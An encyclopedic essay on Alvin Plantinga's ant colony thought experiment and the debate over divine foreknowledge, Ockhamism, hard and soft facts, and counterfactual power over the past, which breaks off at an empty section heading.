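# Plantinga's ant colony case and counterfactual power over the past

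## What argument was the ant colony case written to answer?

The ant colony case is a thought experiment in the philosophy of religion from Alvin Plantinga's *On Ockham's Way Out* (1986). In it, a colony of carpenter ants moved into Paul's yard last Saturday. Paul is able to mow his lawn this afternoon, which would destroy the colony, but he will not. God wants the colony to survive, and if he had foreseen that Paul would mow, he would have kept the ants from moving in. Plantinga concludes that Paul has the power to do something such that, if he did it, the ants would not have arrived last Saturday.

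Plantinga wrote the ant colony case to answer a much older argument, the argument for theological fatalism. Judaism, Christianity and Islam teach that God knows everything and that people are responsible for at least some of what they do. The first teaching seems to imply that God knows every human act in advance, and the second that some of those acts are free. Theological fatalism is the thesis that these are incompatible, because infallible foreknowledge of an act makes the act unavoidable and so unfree. (Plantinga calls it "theological determinism".) The freedom in question is libertarian freedom, which requires the power both to do an act and to refrain from it, and is incompatible with causal determination. The argument is much less of a threat to those who think that a causally determined act can still be free.

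### The argument from the fixity of the past

Augustine considered a simple version of the argument, on which whatever God foreknows must happen, so nobody can avoid it. Necessarily, if God knows that Paul will mow, then Paul will mow, but it does not follow that his mowing is itself necessary. Similarly, if someone sees Socrates sitting, then he must be sitting, but he could have stood instead.

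The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards had a better argument. Suppose, writing in 1986 as Plantinga was, that Paul will mow his lawn in 1999 and that God knew this eighty years ago. (In the ant case Paul does not mow, but the reasoning works equally well for a foreseen refusal.)

1. What is past is now necessary. It might once have gone otherwise, but it is too late for anyone to do anything about it.
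2. God's knowledge that Paul will mow in 1999 existed eighty years ago. It is therefore now necessary that God had it.
3. Whatever has an unbreakable connection with something necessary is itself necessary in the same way.
4. God's foreknowledge is infallible, so it has an unbreakable connection with Paul's mowing.
5. Paul's mowing is therefore necessary in just the way the past is. He cannot refrain, and he will not mow freely.

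Let K stand for God's having known, M for Paul's mowing, □ for logical necessity and N for the necessity of the past. The simple argument goes from K and □(K → M) to □M, which is a fallacy. Edwards's argument instead goes from NK and □(K → M) to NM. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004, revised February 2026), philosophers agree that an argument of roughly this form is valid, and few dispute the third step. Anyone who wants to keep both foreknowledge and libertarian freedom therefore has to find a false premise, and the first step is the obvious candidate.

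That step expresses the fixity of the past, the principle that no one can act in such a way that something that has happened would not have happened. Plantinga separates this from the claim that no one can alter the past. Altering the past would mean making a dated truth false after it had been true, which not even God can do. Nobody can alter the future in that sense either. If Paul will walk out of the door at 9:21, he may well have the power to stay in. If he stayed in, he would not change the future, because it would never have been true that he would walk out. The past and the future differ in control, since Paul can still ensure before 9:21 that he does not walk out at 9:21, but cannot do so afterwards.

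Plantinga thinks that placing God outside time, as Boethius did, does not help much either. God's knowledge would then have no date, but a sentence reporting God's eternal knowledge of the mowing would still have expressed a truth eighty years ago. The mowing follows from that past fact.

The modern debate began with Nelson Pike's 1965 paper "Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action". Pike wrote of what God believed, where Edwards had written of what God knew, and he took God to be essentially omniscient: all-knowing in every possible situation in which he exists, so that a false belief is impossible for him. Pike's example is a man named Jones who mowed last Saturday, but Paul will do as well. Suppose that Paul has mowed, and that eighty years earlier God believed he would. If Paul was nevertheless able to refrain, then on Pike's analysis he was able to do at least one of the following:

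1. something that would have made God's belief false;
2. something that would have made it the case that God did not hold the belief he held;
3. something that would have brought it about that God did not exist at that earlier time.

Essential omniscience rules out the first power, and Plantinga grants that nobody could have the third. Pike also rejects the second, arguing that no one can now do anything about what someone believed in the past. Plantinga points out that on one reading, which is absurd, the second power would let Paul make it true that God both held the belief and did not hold it. On the sensible reading, God did hold the belief, but Paul could have done something such that, if he had done it, God would never have held it. Plantinga sees no good reason to deny Paul that power.

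### Ockham's reply

In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham agreed that the past is in some sense necessary. Medieval philosophers called this accidental necessity, which a truth acquires once it is past and no one can do anything about it. But Ockham noticed that some propositions are about the present or the past only in their wording, and that their truth depends on the future. He denied that these have become necessary.

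Plantinga explains the distinction between hard and soft facts with examples. That Paul mowed in 1981 is a hard fact, one that is genuinely and strictly about the past. That Paul correctly believed that the sun will rise on January 1, 2000 is a soft fact. It is partly about Paul's past state of mind, but the word "correctly" makes it also depend on whether the sun rises that day. An even softer fact is that the proposition "Paul will mow his lawn in 1999" was true eighty years ago. Plantinga doubts that this is a genuine fact about the past at all, since it really amounts to the claim that Paul will mow.

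If only hard facts are fixed, the first step of Edwards's argument is too broad. One reason to narrow it does not involve God. If we replace "God knew eighty years ago that Paul will mow" with "it was true eighty years ago that Paul will mow", the same steps lead to logical fatalism, the thesis that the mere past truth of a prediction makes the predicted act unavoidable. Hardly anyone accepts this thesis. Those who think there are truths about future free acts for God to know usually resist it by treating the past truth of the prediction as a soft fact.

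Ockham can answer the argument from past knowledge with little trouble, since nobody can have known that Paul will mow unless Paul does mow. Pike's version is harder to answer because it relies on past belief, and what somebody believed yesterday looks like a fact about yesterday, whatever happens tomorrow.

### Plantinga's argument that God's past belief is soft

Plantinga answers the argument using Pike's own assumption that God is essentially omniscient. Let M be the proposition that Paul will mow in 1999, and let B be the proposition that God believed M eighty years ago.

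1. If God is essentially omniscient, B entails M.
2. A proposition that entails M is logically equivalent to a conjunction containing M. In this case B is true in exactly the possible situations in which "B and M" is true.
3. No conjunction containing M is strictly about the past. "Paul will mow his lawn in 1999 and Socrates was wise" is not, for example.
4. Logical equivalence preserves hardness: whatever is equivalent to a hard fact is itself a hard fact.
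5. So B is not a hard fact.

Plantinga does not mean that a fact is soft whenever it entails something about the future. "Paul played tennis yesterday" entails that Paul will not play tennis for the first time tomorrow, yet it is a hard fact. The argument depends on M being a paradigm of a contingent statement about the future, and Plantinga adds in a note that he needs the fourth step only for conjunctions that contain such a paradigm. A critic may still ask why the clause about mowing makes a fact soft when the clause about tomorrow's tennis does not. Plantinga answers that people can see the difference, even if nobody can yet state it in general terms.

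Plantinga thinks that God's essential omniscience helps the Ockhamist, although it was supposed to make the problem worse by ruling out the possibility that God was wrong about Paul. Suppose that God is omniscient but might not have been. Then B no longer entails M, so the Ockhamist loses the reason for calling B soft and presumably has to count it as hard and accidentally necessary. Yet God's omniscience would hardly depend on Paul's gardening, so it would still be true that if Paul were to refrain, God would have believed something else. Paul would then have the power to act in such a way that an accidentally necessary truth would have been false, and Plantinga thinks that Ockham would have denied anyone such a power. On Ockham's principles, therefore, foreknowledge threatens freedom only if God is *not* essentially omniscient.

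A second version of the argument adds the traditional doctrine that God exists in every possible situation. God then believes a proposition in exactly the situations where it is true, so "God believed eighty years ago that Paul will mow" is equivalent to "it was true eighty years ago that Paul will mow". Theological fatalism is then true if and only if logical fatalism is true.

### Objections

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of a hard fact. Marilyn Adams, who revived Ockham's reply in 1967, counted a statement as partly about a later time if its truth requires something to happen, or not to happen, at that time. Fischer (1983), in *Freedom and Foreknowledge*, objected that Smith existed on Monday only if he does not exist for the first time on Tuesday, so by Adams's test even Smith's existence on Monday would be a soft fact. Plantinga adapts another of Fischer's counterexamples,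 an either-or statement, to Friesland: eighty years ago either God knew, or Paul believed, that Friesland will rule the world in 2000. This entails nothing about Friesland's future, since Paul might have believed it wrongly. But if Friesland does come to rule the world, the statement is true only because of what God knew, since Paul was too young to believe anything eighty years ago, and so it ought to be soft.

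Plantinga responds that clear cases suffice. If everyone agrees that M is not a hard fact about the past, he can argue from that without defining "hard fact". This seems fair, though his argument then depends entirely on the principle that extends M's softness to God's belief.

Fischer's main objection concerns God's past belief. He suggests that ordinary soft facts are soft because the same past event counts as one thing or another depending on what happens later. Smith's state of mind on Monday counts as knowledge that Jones will mow if Jones does mow, and as mere belief if he doesn't. So God's belief could be soft only if the same state of God's mind would have been a different belief, or no belief, had Jones refrained. Fischer finds that implausible and thinks it would greatly diminish God's omniscience. The Ockhamist can say that God's mind would have been in a different state altogether.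 Fischer replies that the belief then no longer resembles the soft facts with which the Ockhamist had grouped it, and looks like a real past state, as much a part of the past as any other.

Jäger (2017), in *Fischer's Fate with Fatalism*, gives a good answer on Plantinga's behalf. Fischer rejects logical fatalism, so he must hold that the past truth of "Paul will mow" is soft. But if an essentially omniscient God exists, his past belief entails that past truth, and Jäger argues that hardness passes from a fact to the contingent facts it entails. The same truth would then be soft in a world without God and hard in a world with him. Fischer might accept this, since theological fatalism is the view that being foreseen affects what a person can avoid. He would still have to explain how a belief that does nothing to Paul could have that effect. Fischer also has a fallback position, that God's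 beliefs are soft facts but are fixed because they have a hard core. Widerker argues in *Why God's beliefs are not hard-type soft facts* that the notion of such facts is incoherent.

Hunt (2002), in *The Compatibility of Divine Determinism and Human Freedom*, attacks the appeal to equivalence. Hunt agrees with Plantinga that foreknowledge leaves people free, but he thinks this is a bad way to show it, because similar reasoning would make freedom compatible with divine determinism, which no libertarian can accept. A being is "omnificent" if, for whatever happens, something the being does is causally sufficient for it and nothing else is. If God is omnificent in every possible situation, then "Adam eats of the tree" is equivalent to "God determines Adam to eat of the tree". Adam's eating is consistent with his eating freely, so, by substituting the equivalent proposition, we can conclude that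 God's determining Adam to eat is also consistent with Adam's eating freely.

Hunt aims this parody first at an argument by Ted Warfield, which he treats as closely related to Plantinga's. He objects that "equivalent" has two senses. If it means that two statements express the same fact, softness certainly carries over, but God's past belief about Paul is not the same fact as Paul's mowing. If it means only that the statements are true in the same possible situations, they are equivalent, given the traditional doctrine of God, but it is not obvious that softness carries over. Even if it does, someone convinced that God's past belief is hard, and that the past truth of "Paul will mow" is soft, can reverse the argument and conclude that the two are not equivalent, and so that no necessarily existing, essentially omniscient God exists.

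Hunt also finds it odd that foreknowledge of only some people's acts would threaten those people's freedom, but complete knowledge would not. This counts against Plantinga's second version, which requires belief and truth to coincide everywhere, but not against the first, which requires only that God's belief about Paul could not have been false.

The parody itself is harder to answer. Suppose that eighty years ago God decreed that Paul will mow, and that God's decrees cannot fail. The decree entails the mowing, so by Plantinga's reasoning the decree is a soft fact too. Plantinga can reply that a soft fact may still be beyond anyone's control. Fischer's example is the fact that it was true on Monday that the sun would rise on Wednesday. On Tuesday this is a soft fact about Monday, but nobody can do anything about it. A decree might take away Paul's freedom by causing him to mow, whereas a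 belief would not cause him to mow. But then the softness of God's belief removes one reason for thinking Paul unfree without showing that he is free, and the defence depends mostly on the difference between believing and causing. Hunt thinks the defence should have begun with that difference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry ends its survey of Ockhamism by objecting that God's past beliefs seem as good a candidate for being strictly past as an explosion last week, and that without an independent reason for treating them differently, the solution is hard to defend against the charge of being ad hoc. This is a little severe on Plantinga, since theists did not invent essential omniscience to escape fatalism. But he does not explain what God's believing consists in, in a way that would make sense of how God's past beliefs could be soft facts, or facts not strictly about the past.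 Michael Nelson attempted such an account in 2024. He separated the content of a divine belief, which exists however the future goes, from God's attitude of affirming or denying it, which depends on the future. Others have set aside the distinction between hard and soft facts. In *Foreknowledge and Freedom*, Trenton Merricks takes the fundamental question to be whether God's beliefs about what a person will do depend on what that person will do.

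## What happens in the ant colony case, and what follows from it?

The argument so far has been about God's beliefs, which are an unusual kind of past fact, but the ant colony case is about an ordinary event in a garden. Plantinga came to the case while trying to define accidental necessity.

Plantinga had no definition of accidental necessity to start from. It is supposed to be neither logical nor causal necessity, and Ockham and Edwards did not explain what else it might be. Defining the accidentally necessary truths as those strictly about the past would not help, because the fatalist claims that truths about the future can acquire the same necessity by following from them. But people who believe in accidental necessity usually explain it by saying what agents can no longer do. For example, it is too late now for anyone, even God, to see to it that Abraham never existed. Plantinga turns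 this explanation into his definition (31). A true proposition is accidentally necessary at a given time if and only if it is impossible that the proposition be true at that time while someone has the power, then or later, to do something such that, if they did it, the proposition would have been false.

At first this fits Ockham's view. God's past belief that Paul would mow is not accidentally necessary, since Paul may be able to refrain, and an essentially omniscient God would then have believed something else. Plantinga admits that (31) rests on a generous idea of power over a truth. By the same standard, everyone has the power to make it false that two and two are five, since that would be false whatever anyone did. He thinks this does no harm here, and the ant colony case does not depend on that generous idea.

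### The case line by line

1. A colony of carpenter ants moved into Paul's yard last Saturday. It is still fragile, and if the ants stayed and Paul mowed this afternoon, he would destroy it.
2. God, for reasons of his own, intends the colony to survive.
3. Paul will not mow this afternoon, and God, who is essentially omniscient, knew in advance that he would not.
4. If Paul were to mow this afternoon, God would have foreknown that he would mow.
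5. If God had foreknown that Paul would mow, he would have prevented the ants from moving in.
6. So if Paul were to mow this afternoon, the ants would not have moved in last Saturday.
7. Paul has the power to mow this afternoon.
8. So Paul has the power to do something such that, if he did it, the proposition "That colony of carpenter ants moved into Paul's yard last Saturday" would have been false.

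Plantinga numbers the proposition about the ants (34). By the test of (31), it is not accidentally necessary.

The ants move into the yard by themselves, without God putting them there. God has no need to stop them because he knows that Paul will not mow the grass. Paul therefore never uses the power over the past that he has according to the argument.

Line 1, on which Paul would destroy the colony by mowing, is consistent with line 6, on which there would be no colony for him to destroy. Line 1 adds a condition. It is about what would happen if Paul mowed *and the ants were there*, which is a more remote situation, one in which God did not protect them. Adding a condition to a counterfactual often changes what would happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a match that would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if someone had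 struck it in a room without oxygen.

### Chaining the counterfactuals

Plantinga gets line 6 by combining lines 4 and 5. If Paul mowed, God would have foreknown it, and if God had foreknown it, he would have kept the ants out. So if Paul mowed, God would have kept the ants out. Most philosophers think this form of argument is invalid. Robert Stalnaker's counterexample concerns J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely patriotic director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor to his country. But it does not follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor, since he would have been a patriotic Russian. The inference fails because when we suppose only that Hoover was a communist, we imagine him as an American.

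The ant argument does not go wrong in this way if, as the traditional doctrine holds, God exists and is omniscient in every possible situation. "Paul mows this afternoon" and "God foreknew that Paul would mow this afternoon" are then true in exactly the same possible situations, so supposing either one takes us to the same situations. Equivalent propositions can replace each other after "if", and applying this rule to line 5 gives line 6 without any chaining.

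A second route assumes less about God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* lists, along with the replacement rule, a restricted form of chaining called Limited Transitivity. Writing X > Y for "if X were so, Y would be so", the rule is:

X > Y and (X and Y) > Z together entail X > Z.

Let M be Paul's mowing this afternoon, F God's having foreknown it, and S the ants' having stayed away. Line 4 is M > F and line 5 is F > S. Nobody can foreknow what does not happen, so F is equivalent to "M and F", and line 5 therefore gives (M and F) > S. From this and line 4, Limited Transitivity gives M > S, which is line 6. Limited Transitivity does not support the inference in Hoover's case, because a Hoover who was both Russian by birth and a communist would not have been a traitor.

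This route needs only the truth of line 4, not God's existence in every possible situation. That affects whether an atheist can accept the case. An atheist can grant that there might have been a God who would have foreseen whatever Paul did, but not that there might have been a God who exists in every possible situation. On the usual logic of possibility, if such a being is possible, it actually exists.

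Both rules are open to some dispute. The replacement rule causes problems for some conditionals with "or" in the if-clause, but the ant case contains no such conditionals. Some philosophers hold that ordinary chaining is valid and that examples like Hoover's depend on a shift of context between the premises. On their view, line 6 is even easier to reach. A critic who accepts both rules has to attack a premise, and the obvious choice is the premise that Paul is able to mow.

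### How much of the past is open in this sense?

Plantinga's story only has to be possible, not true. According to (31), a truth is accidentally necessary only if it *could not* be true while someone had the relevant power over it, so one possible case is enough to show that (34) is not accidentally necessary. Plantinga also considers a definition on which only powers people actually have count. More truths about the past might then be accidentally necessary, but we would seldom have reason to think that any particular one was, because we do not know what God would have done differently had he foreseen different acts.

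The same reasoning applies to larger events. Suppose you will face a decision in which one option would greatly change the course of human history. If you were going to take that option, God might have foreseen it and acted very differently from the start, perhaps by not creating Abraham. So it is possible that you can do something such that, if you did it, Abraham would never have existed. Likewise, there might be something you can do such that, if you did it, the Peloponnesian War would never have taken place. Plantinga thinks this is monumentally unlikely but still possible, so neither Abraham's existence nor the war is accidentally necessary on (31).

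Counterfactual power over the past has limits. You cannot have the power to do something such that, if you did it, you would never have existed, since you would have to exist to do it. Someone else might have that power over your existence, however. Nor could any contingent agent, meaning one who might not have existed, act in such a way that there would never have been any contingent agents. It is therefore accidentally necessary that there have been such agents, and Plantinga finds it hard to think of a stronger contingent truth that is accidentally necessary.

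The case is awkward for Ockham as well as for the fatalist. Ockham held that hard facts about the past are accidentally necessary and that only soft facts are exempt. But the ants' arrival is a hard fact if anything is. Unlike God's belief, it does not entail that Paul will leave his lawn alone, and "the ants moved in last Saturday" does not refer, even implicitly, to this afternoon.

Later Ockhamists have mostly kept to Ockham's position. Pendergraft and Coates, in *No (New) Troubles with Ockhamism*, take both sides of the foreknowledge debate to accept that we lack even counterfactual power over hard facts, though they acknowledge in a note that an Ockhamist might reject this. They discuss a case from David Widerker that closely resembles Plantinga's. God foresees that Jones will mow his lawn and warns Smith, whose puppy is asleep in Jones's long grass. Smith hears a voice and comes to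 believe that the puppy is in danger. If Jones can refrain from mowing, it seems that he can act in such a way that Smith would never have heard the voice. Widerker finds that power absurd and concludes that Jones cannot refrain. Plantinga instead starts from the premise that Paul can mow and concludes that Paul has counterfactual power over whether the ants moved in last Saturday.

Fischer notes that John Turk Saunders went this far before Plantinga, holding in the 1960s that neither soft facts nor hard facts need be fixed. The idea doesn't require God either. In a note, Plantinga asks whether he might know his wife or child so well that he correctly believes she will do one thing, although she is able to do another, and although he would have believed differently if she were going to do the other. His belief is an ordinary human state of mind and, on most views, a hard fact. The ant case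 extends the idea from what someone believed to what someone did because of a belief.

### Repairing the definition

Plantinga concludes that (31) does not capture what people mean when they say that the past, unlike the future, is out of our control. He doubts the difference is that fewer truths about the past than about the future depend on what we do, because we know very little about how far our power extends in either direction. He suspects the difference has to do with causation. Paul may be able to act in such a way that the ants would not have moved in, but surely neither he nor God can now *cause* it to be true that they did not. Defining the difference in terms of causing would require settling whether causes can come after their effects and how causation is related to counterfactuals. Plantinga leaves those questions aside and uses logical entailment instead.

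Definition (39) changes one clause of (31), which required only that the proposition would have been false if the agent had done the thing. Under (39) that conditional must hold necessarily, so the agent's doing the thing must entail that the proposition is false. Paul's mowing does not entail that the ants stayed away, because in some possible situations God does not care about the ants and Paul mows over them. To keep the ants out, Paul's act would need what Plantinga calls God's "fore-cooperation". But if God is essentially omniscient, Paul's mowing by itself entails that God never believed Paul would not mow.

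In (42), Plantinga limits the new test to basic actions. Otherwise, "so acting that the ants would not have moved in" might count as an action. Paul could perform it, since he can mow, and performing it entails that the ants did not move in, so their arrival would fail the test as well. An agent performs an action *directly* if he does not have to do something else to perform it. Plantinga is inclined to agree with Roderick Chisholm that the only such actions are undertakings, or tryings. An action is *basic* for someone if directly doing something, together with normal conditions, is causally sufficient for it. Raising an arm is basic, but starting a war and so acting that some ants would have stayed away are not.

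Mowing a lawn is less clearly a basic action than raising an arm, because it takes a working mower as well as a working body. Plantinga needs mowing to count as basic, because otherwise God's belief about Paul's mowing may be accidentally necessary. He can probably include a working mower among the normal conditions, which he describes only loosely.

Edward Wierenga pointed out to Plantinga a further difficulty with acts that take more than one person. Suppose God foreknew that Smith and Jones will not freely cooperate in mowing the lawn. Neither person's basic actions alone entail that this is false, because the other might not join in. Under (42), God's foreknowledge of their failure to cooperate would therefore be accidentally necessary. Definition (44), the last in the series, allows for joint action. A truth is accidentally necessary at a time if and only if it is not possible both that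 it is true then and that one or more agents have the power, then or later, to perform basic actions that together entail its falsehood.

The ants' arrival passes this test. God could have kept the ants out, but he would have had to do so by last Saturday, and (44) covers only what agents can do from now on. Nothing that Paul, God or anyone else can still do, separately or together, entails that the ants stayed away. So (34) is accidentally necessary. Yet Paul can still mow, and if he did, the ants would not have moved in.

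Accidental necessity in the sense of (44) rules out anyone's now doing something that would by itself guarantee that the past had been otherwise. It does not rule out counterfactual power over the past, and it is weaker than its name suggests. In an example from Plantinga's appendix, everything Paul believed at noon yesterday was true, and one thing he believed was that Jones will not mow for the next three days. Each of these facts is accidentally necessary on (44), since Jones's mowing tomorrow would not entail the falsehood of either one alone. Together they entail that Jones will not mow, yet he may still be able to mow. Accidental necessity in this sense passes from a truth to whatever that truth entails, but not from two truths to their conjunction.

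Plantinga does not offer (44) as a complete analysis of the ordinary idea. If Paul was born outside Friesland but will go for a walk tomorrow, then the statement that either he was born in Friesland or he will go for a walk tomorrow is true. Intuitively, its truth is still up to Paul, because he can stay at home. But his staying at home does not entail that he was born elsewhere, so the statement is accidentally necessary under (44). In a note, Plantinga sketches a more complicated definition to deal with such cases. He claims only that truths strictly about the past satisfy (44) and that contingent truths about the future typically do not.

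This raises a problem for Edwards's argument. If "the past is necessary" is meant in the sense of (31), the ant case shows that it is false even of hard facts. If it is meant in the sense of (44), it is true of hard facts but not of God's past belief about Paul, because Paul's acting differently would entail that God never held that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on foreknowledge says that Plantinga defines accidental necessity by the lack of counterfactual power. That is a fair account of (31), but he gives up that definition because of the ant case.

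### Altering, causing and counterfactual power

Linville (1993), in *Divine foreknowledge and the libertarian conception of human freedom*, draws on William Hasker's work to distinguish three powers that someone might claim to have. Plantinga's conclusion is easy to mistake for the claim that Paul can reach into the past and remove the ants.

Nobody can *alter* the past or the future. Plantinga's story involves no such change, because if Paul mowed, the ants would never have arrived. Linville explains the difference using possible worlds, or complete ways that things might go. The ants arrive in the actual world, and Paul cannot make that same world one in which they don't. But he may be able to act in such a way that a different world, in which they never arrive, would have been the actual one.

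To *cause* the past, Paul would have to do something this afternoon that had effects last Saturday. Plantinga does not give him that power either. In the story, God's foreknowledge would lead him to keep the ants away, and he would act before Saturday, so God's action would still come before its effect. Whether Paul's action causes God's foreknowledge is a separate question, and Plantinga does not say that it does.

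To have *counterfactual power* over the past, Paul need only be able to do something such that, if he did it, the past would have been different. Linville uses baseball to show how this differs from causing the past. Suppose Williams will hit a home run only if Feller pitches low and away, and Williams hits one. Then Feller must have pitched low and away, but Williams did not make him do so.

The distinction depends on what causation is. On a simple theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. By that standard, Paul's not mowing his lawn this afternoon causes the ants to arrive last Saturday, because they would not have come if he had mowed. Plantinga has to reject this theory, but most philosophers reject it too, for reasons unrelated to foreknowledge.

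Counterfactual power over something that did happen is also a power that nobody ever uses. If Paul mowed, the ants would not have arrived last Saturday, and there would be no arrival for him to have had power over. So no one could ever see Paul undo a past arrival by mowing.

The notion of *bringing something about* falls between causing it and having mere counterfactual power over it. William Lane Craig's *Hasker On Divine Knowledge* quotes Hasker's explanation that an agent brings something about when it is the case in consequence of what the agent does. Plantinga avoids saying that Paul can bring about the past in this sense, but Hasker argues that Plantinga must accept this, and that anyone who can act differently from how God foresaw must be able to bring about God's past beliefs.

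## Does Paul really have this power?

Someone who thinks Paul cannot mow this afternoon can accept every other premise of the ant colony case and still reject its conclusion. God may have foreseen that Paul would not mow, and may have been ready to keep the ants out if Paul were going to mow. But if Paul is unable to mow, he has no power over whether the ants came.

### Ability and the actual past

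Pike's account of what a person can do implies that Paul cannot mow. Pike held that when we ask what someone can do at a given time, we must hold the past fixed. As Plantinga formulates the account, a person can refrain from an act at a time if and only if there is a possible world in which the person refrains and whose history up to that time is indistinguishable from that of the actual world. Pike was writing about Jones, who did mow, but the account applies equally to Paul. In every possible world with the same history, God believes that Paul will not mow. An essentially omniscient God cannot be wrong, so Paul does not mow in any of those worlds.

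Plantinga agrees that logical possibility is not enough for ability. There are possible worlds in which he memorizes Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* in half an hour, but he can't do it. He objects that Pike has not explained what makes two histories distinguishable. If a difference in what an essentially omniscient being believed is enough, then presumably so is a difference in what someone correctly believed about Paul's afternoon, or in which predictions about it were true. But then the truth last week of "Paul will not mow" would be enough to make him unable to mow, and Pike's account would lead to logical fatalism.

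Pike could reply that only some facts about the past have to stay the same. If these are the accidentally necessary truths, as Plantinga's final definition (44) defines them, then Jones cannot mow tomorrow, merely because Paul believed that he wouldn't and all of Paul's beliefs were true. If they are the hard facts, Plantinga says, the account no longer helps Pike, because God's past belief is a soft fact. Plantinga also doubts that sharing the hard facts is *sufficient* for ability. His reason involves a predictor who could have been wrong but would not have been. He suggests instead that what people can do depends on which acts they can perform directly and what would happen if they performed them.

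Todd and Fischer (2013), in *The Truth about Foreknowledge*, distinguish two ways of stating that the hard past is fixed:

- **Counterfactual version:** if some hard fact about the past would not have been a fact had a person done a certain thing, then the person cannot do it.
- **Possible-worlds version:** a person can do something only if there is a possible world with the same hard facts about the past in which the person does it.

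If Paul can mow, the ant case refutes the counterfactual version. But Todd and Fischer think Plantinga can keep the possible-worlds version, since in some possible world the ants arrive, God does not care about them, and Paul mows over them. That is not what would have happened if Paul had mowed, but because it is possible, his mowing is consistent with the ants' arrival. This reading would also explain why Plantinga argues at such length that God's beliefs are soft, even though he thinks people can have counterfactual power over hard facts too.

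In *Fischer on Foreknowledge and Explanatory Dependence*, Swenson (2017) doubts this works. Suppose God intended, for reasons that had nothing to do with Paul, to keep the ants away from all mown lawns. That intention and the ants' presence in the yard together appear to entail that Paul does not mow. In any world where he mows over the ants, God had a different intention, and so the past is different. Plantinga could call the intention soft, since it entails that the ants will avoid mown lawns. But nothing in the future explains why God had it, and Swenson thinks past facts of that kind should stay fixed. The same difficulty arose earlier over God's decrees.

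Plantinga might compare this with his example of Paul's true beliefs, where two past facts together also rule out someone's mowing, though neither does so alone. But the fact that all of Paul's beliefs were true is plainly soft, so the comparison helps only if God's intention is soft too.

### The charge of begging the question

Plantinga stipulates that Paul is able to mow. Fischer objects that Plantinga is not entitled to this, because the argument for theological fatalism is meant to cast doubt on ordinary judgments about what people can do. The dispute is over whether Paul can mow this afternoon, given that God foresaw that he wouldn't, and not over whether he knows how to mow a lawn.

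This is a good objection to anyone who uses the ant case to refute fatalism. But Plantinga introduces the case only after arguing that Edwards's and Pike's arguments fail, and he says that from then on he will assume that foreknowledge and freedom are compatible. He uses the ants to work out what follows from that assumption, so the case gives fatalists who reject his earlier arguments no reason to change their minds.

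Thomas Flint turned Fischer's charge back on him. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini had given the fact that Kennedy was assassinated 49 years before they wrote their paper as an example of a soft fact. They assumed they could have waited another year to write it, in which case this would not have been a fact. Flint asked what entitled them to assume that. Fischer (2017) answers in *Our Fate: Replies to My Critics* that he starts with the principle that the hard past is fixed, not with a claim about what anyone is able to do. He says that a fair-minded agnostic would accept this principle but not the claim that every fact about the past is fixed, and that the principle gives no reason to think he and Tognazzini could not have waited.

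Fischer then imagines Paul chained to his bed. Paul can mow only if he is not chained, but he is chained and can do nothing about it this afternoon. Likewise, Jones can refrain from an act only if God did not believe he would do it. God did believe it, and Fischer thinks Jones can do nothing about that either.

The two situations are less alike than Fischer suggests. If Paul tried to mow while chained to his bed, the chains would stop him, but if he tried in Plantinga's story, he would succeed, and God would have believed something else all along. This difference matters most on Plantinga's suggestion about ability. Fischer could reply that Paul cannot even try, since God also foresaw that he would not, but this is convincing only if God's belief is already fixed, which the comparison with the chains was supposed to show.

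Cyr and Law (2020), in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and Dependence*, show how to defend Paul's freedom without assuming it. They are answering a charge that Fischer and Tognazzini brought against Trenton Merricks and others, but their answer also applies to Plantinga's case. Cyr and Law adopt Angelika Kratzer's analysis of "can", on which "Paul can mow" means roughly that his mowing is possible given the relevant facts. They propose excluding facts that depend on what Paul does. God's belief about the mowing depends on what Paul does, so *if* Paul could have mowed had no one foreseen what he would do, God's foreknowledge does not take that ability away. Even someone who thinks Paul unfree for some other reason can accept this conditional. Cyr and Law do not take a stand on whether the defence succeeds, but a fatalist would have to challenge its claims about dependence.

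### Bringing about the past

William Hasker argues that Plantinga cannot stop at counterfactual power. He relies on a power entailment principle, which Craig quotes in *Hasker On Divine Knowledge*:

If P entails Q and Q is false, then anyone who is able to bring about P is also able to bring about Q.

The clause requiring Q to be false is needed because every proposition entails that two and two are four, and nobody has the power to bring that about. Suppose P is "Paul mows this afternoon" and Q is "God never believed that Paul would not mow". Given God's essential omniscience, P entails Q, and Q is false because God did believe that Paul would not mow. So if Paul has the power to bring it about that he mows, he also has the power to bring it about that God never held a belief that God in fact held. Hasker thinks nobody could have that power.

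The principle does not apply to the ants, since Paul's mowing does not entail that they stayed away. To cover them, Hasker would have to add that someone who can bring about a belief of God's can also bring about what God would do because of that belief. The addition is natural, because Hasker explains that a person brings something about when it is the case in consequence of what they do, but it does not follow from the principle.

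Flint objects to the principle. He agrees that if two propositions are logically equivalent and someone has causal power over the truth of one, the truth of the other must also be up to that person. But he sees no reason why the person must have the same *kind* of power over both. Paul could have causal power over his mowing and only counterfactual power over God's belief. Hasker replies that bringing about need not be causal, and that counterfactual power over something is not enough to make it up to you. Craig thinks this misses the point. Flint's claim is that God's belief is up to Paul because Paul can bring about something that entails it, not that counterfactual power is enough by itself. Craig therefore offers Flint a weaker principle, on which S's power to bring about P makes it *up to* S whether Q is true, without giving S the power to bring about Q.

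Craig also argues that Hasker's principle would do little harm if it were true. In Hasker's weak sense, anyone who mows today brings it about that "He will mow" was true last week. If God is essentially omniscient, the mower also indirectly brings it about that God believed it. Craig explains why this is not absurd with a medieval distinction that is much the same as Plantinga's two readings of Pike. Paul needs only the harmless power, not the power to make it true that God both held the belief and did not hold it.

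Hasker answers that libertarian freedom requires the power to act in one's actual circumstances, which he says include all the hard facts. Someone who is able to do something in general, but can't do it in those circumstances, lacks the freedom that libertarians care about. Craig replies that Hasker has not shown that God's past belief is a hard fact.

That reply cannot be used for the ants, because Hasker treats a truth as hard if it is consistent with there being no later times, and the ants could have moved in even if the world had ended that night. Craig, however, denies that passing this test puts a fact beyond anyone's power, and he cites Plantinga as having shown this "on Ockhamist principles". The qualification matters because someone who does not already think a foreseen agent can do otherwise will not accept that Plantinga has shown this.

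### Widerker's chain of causes

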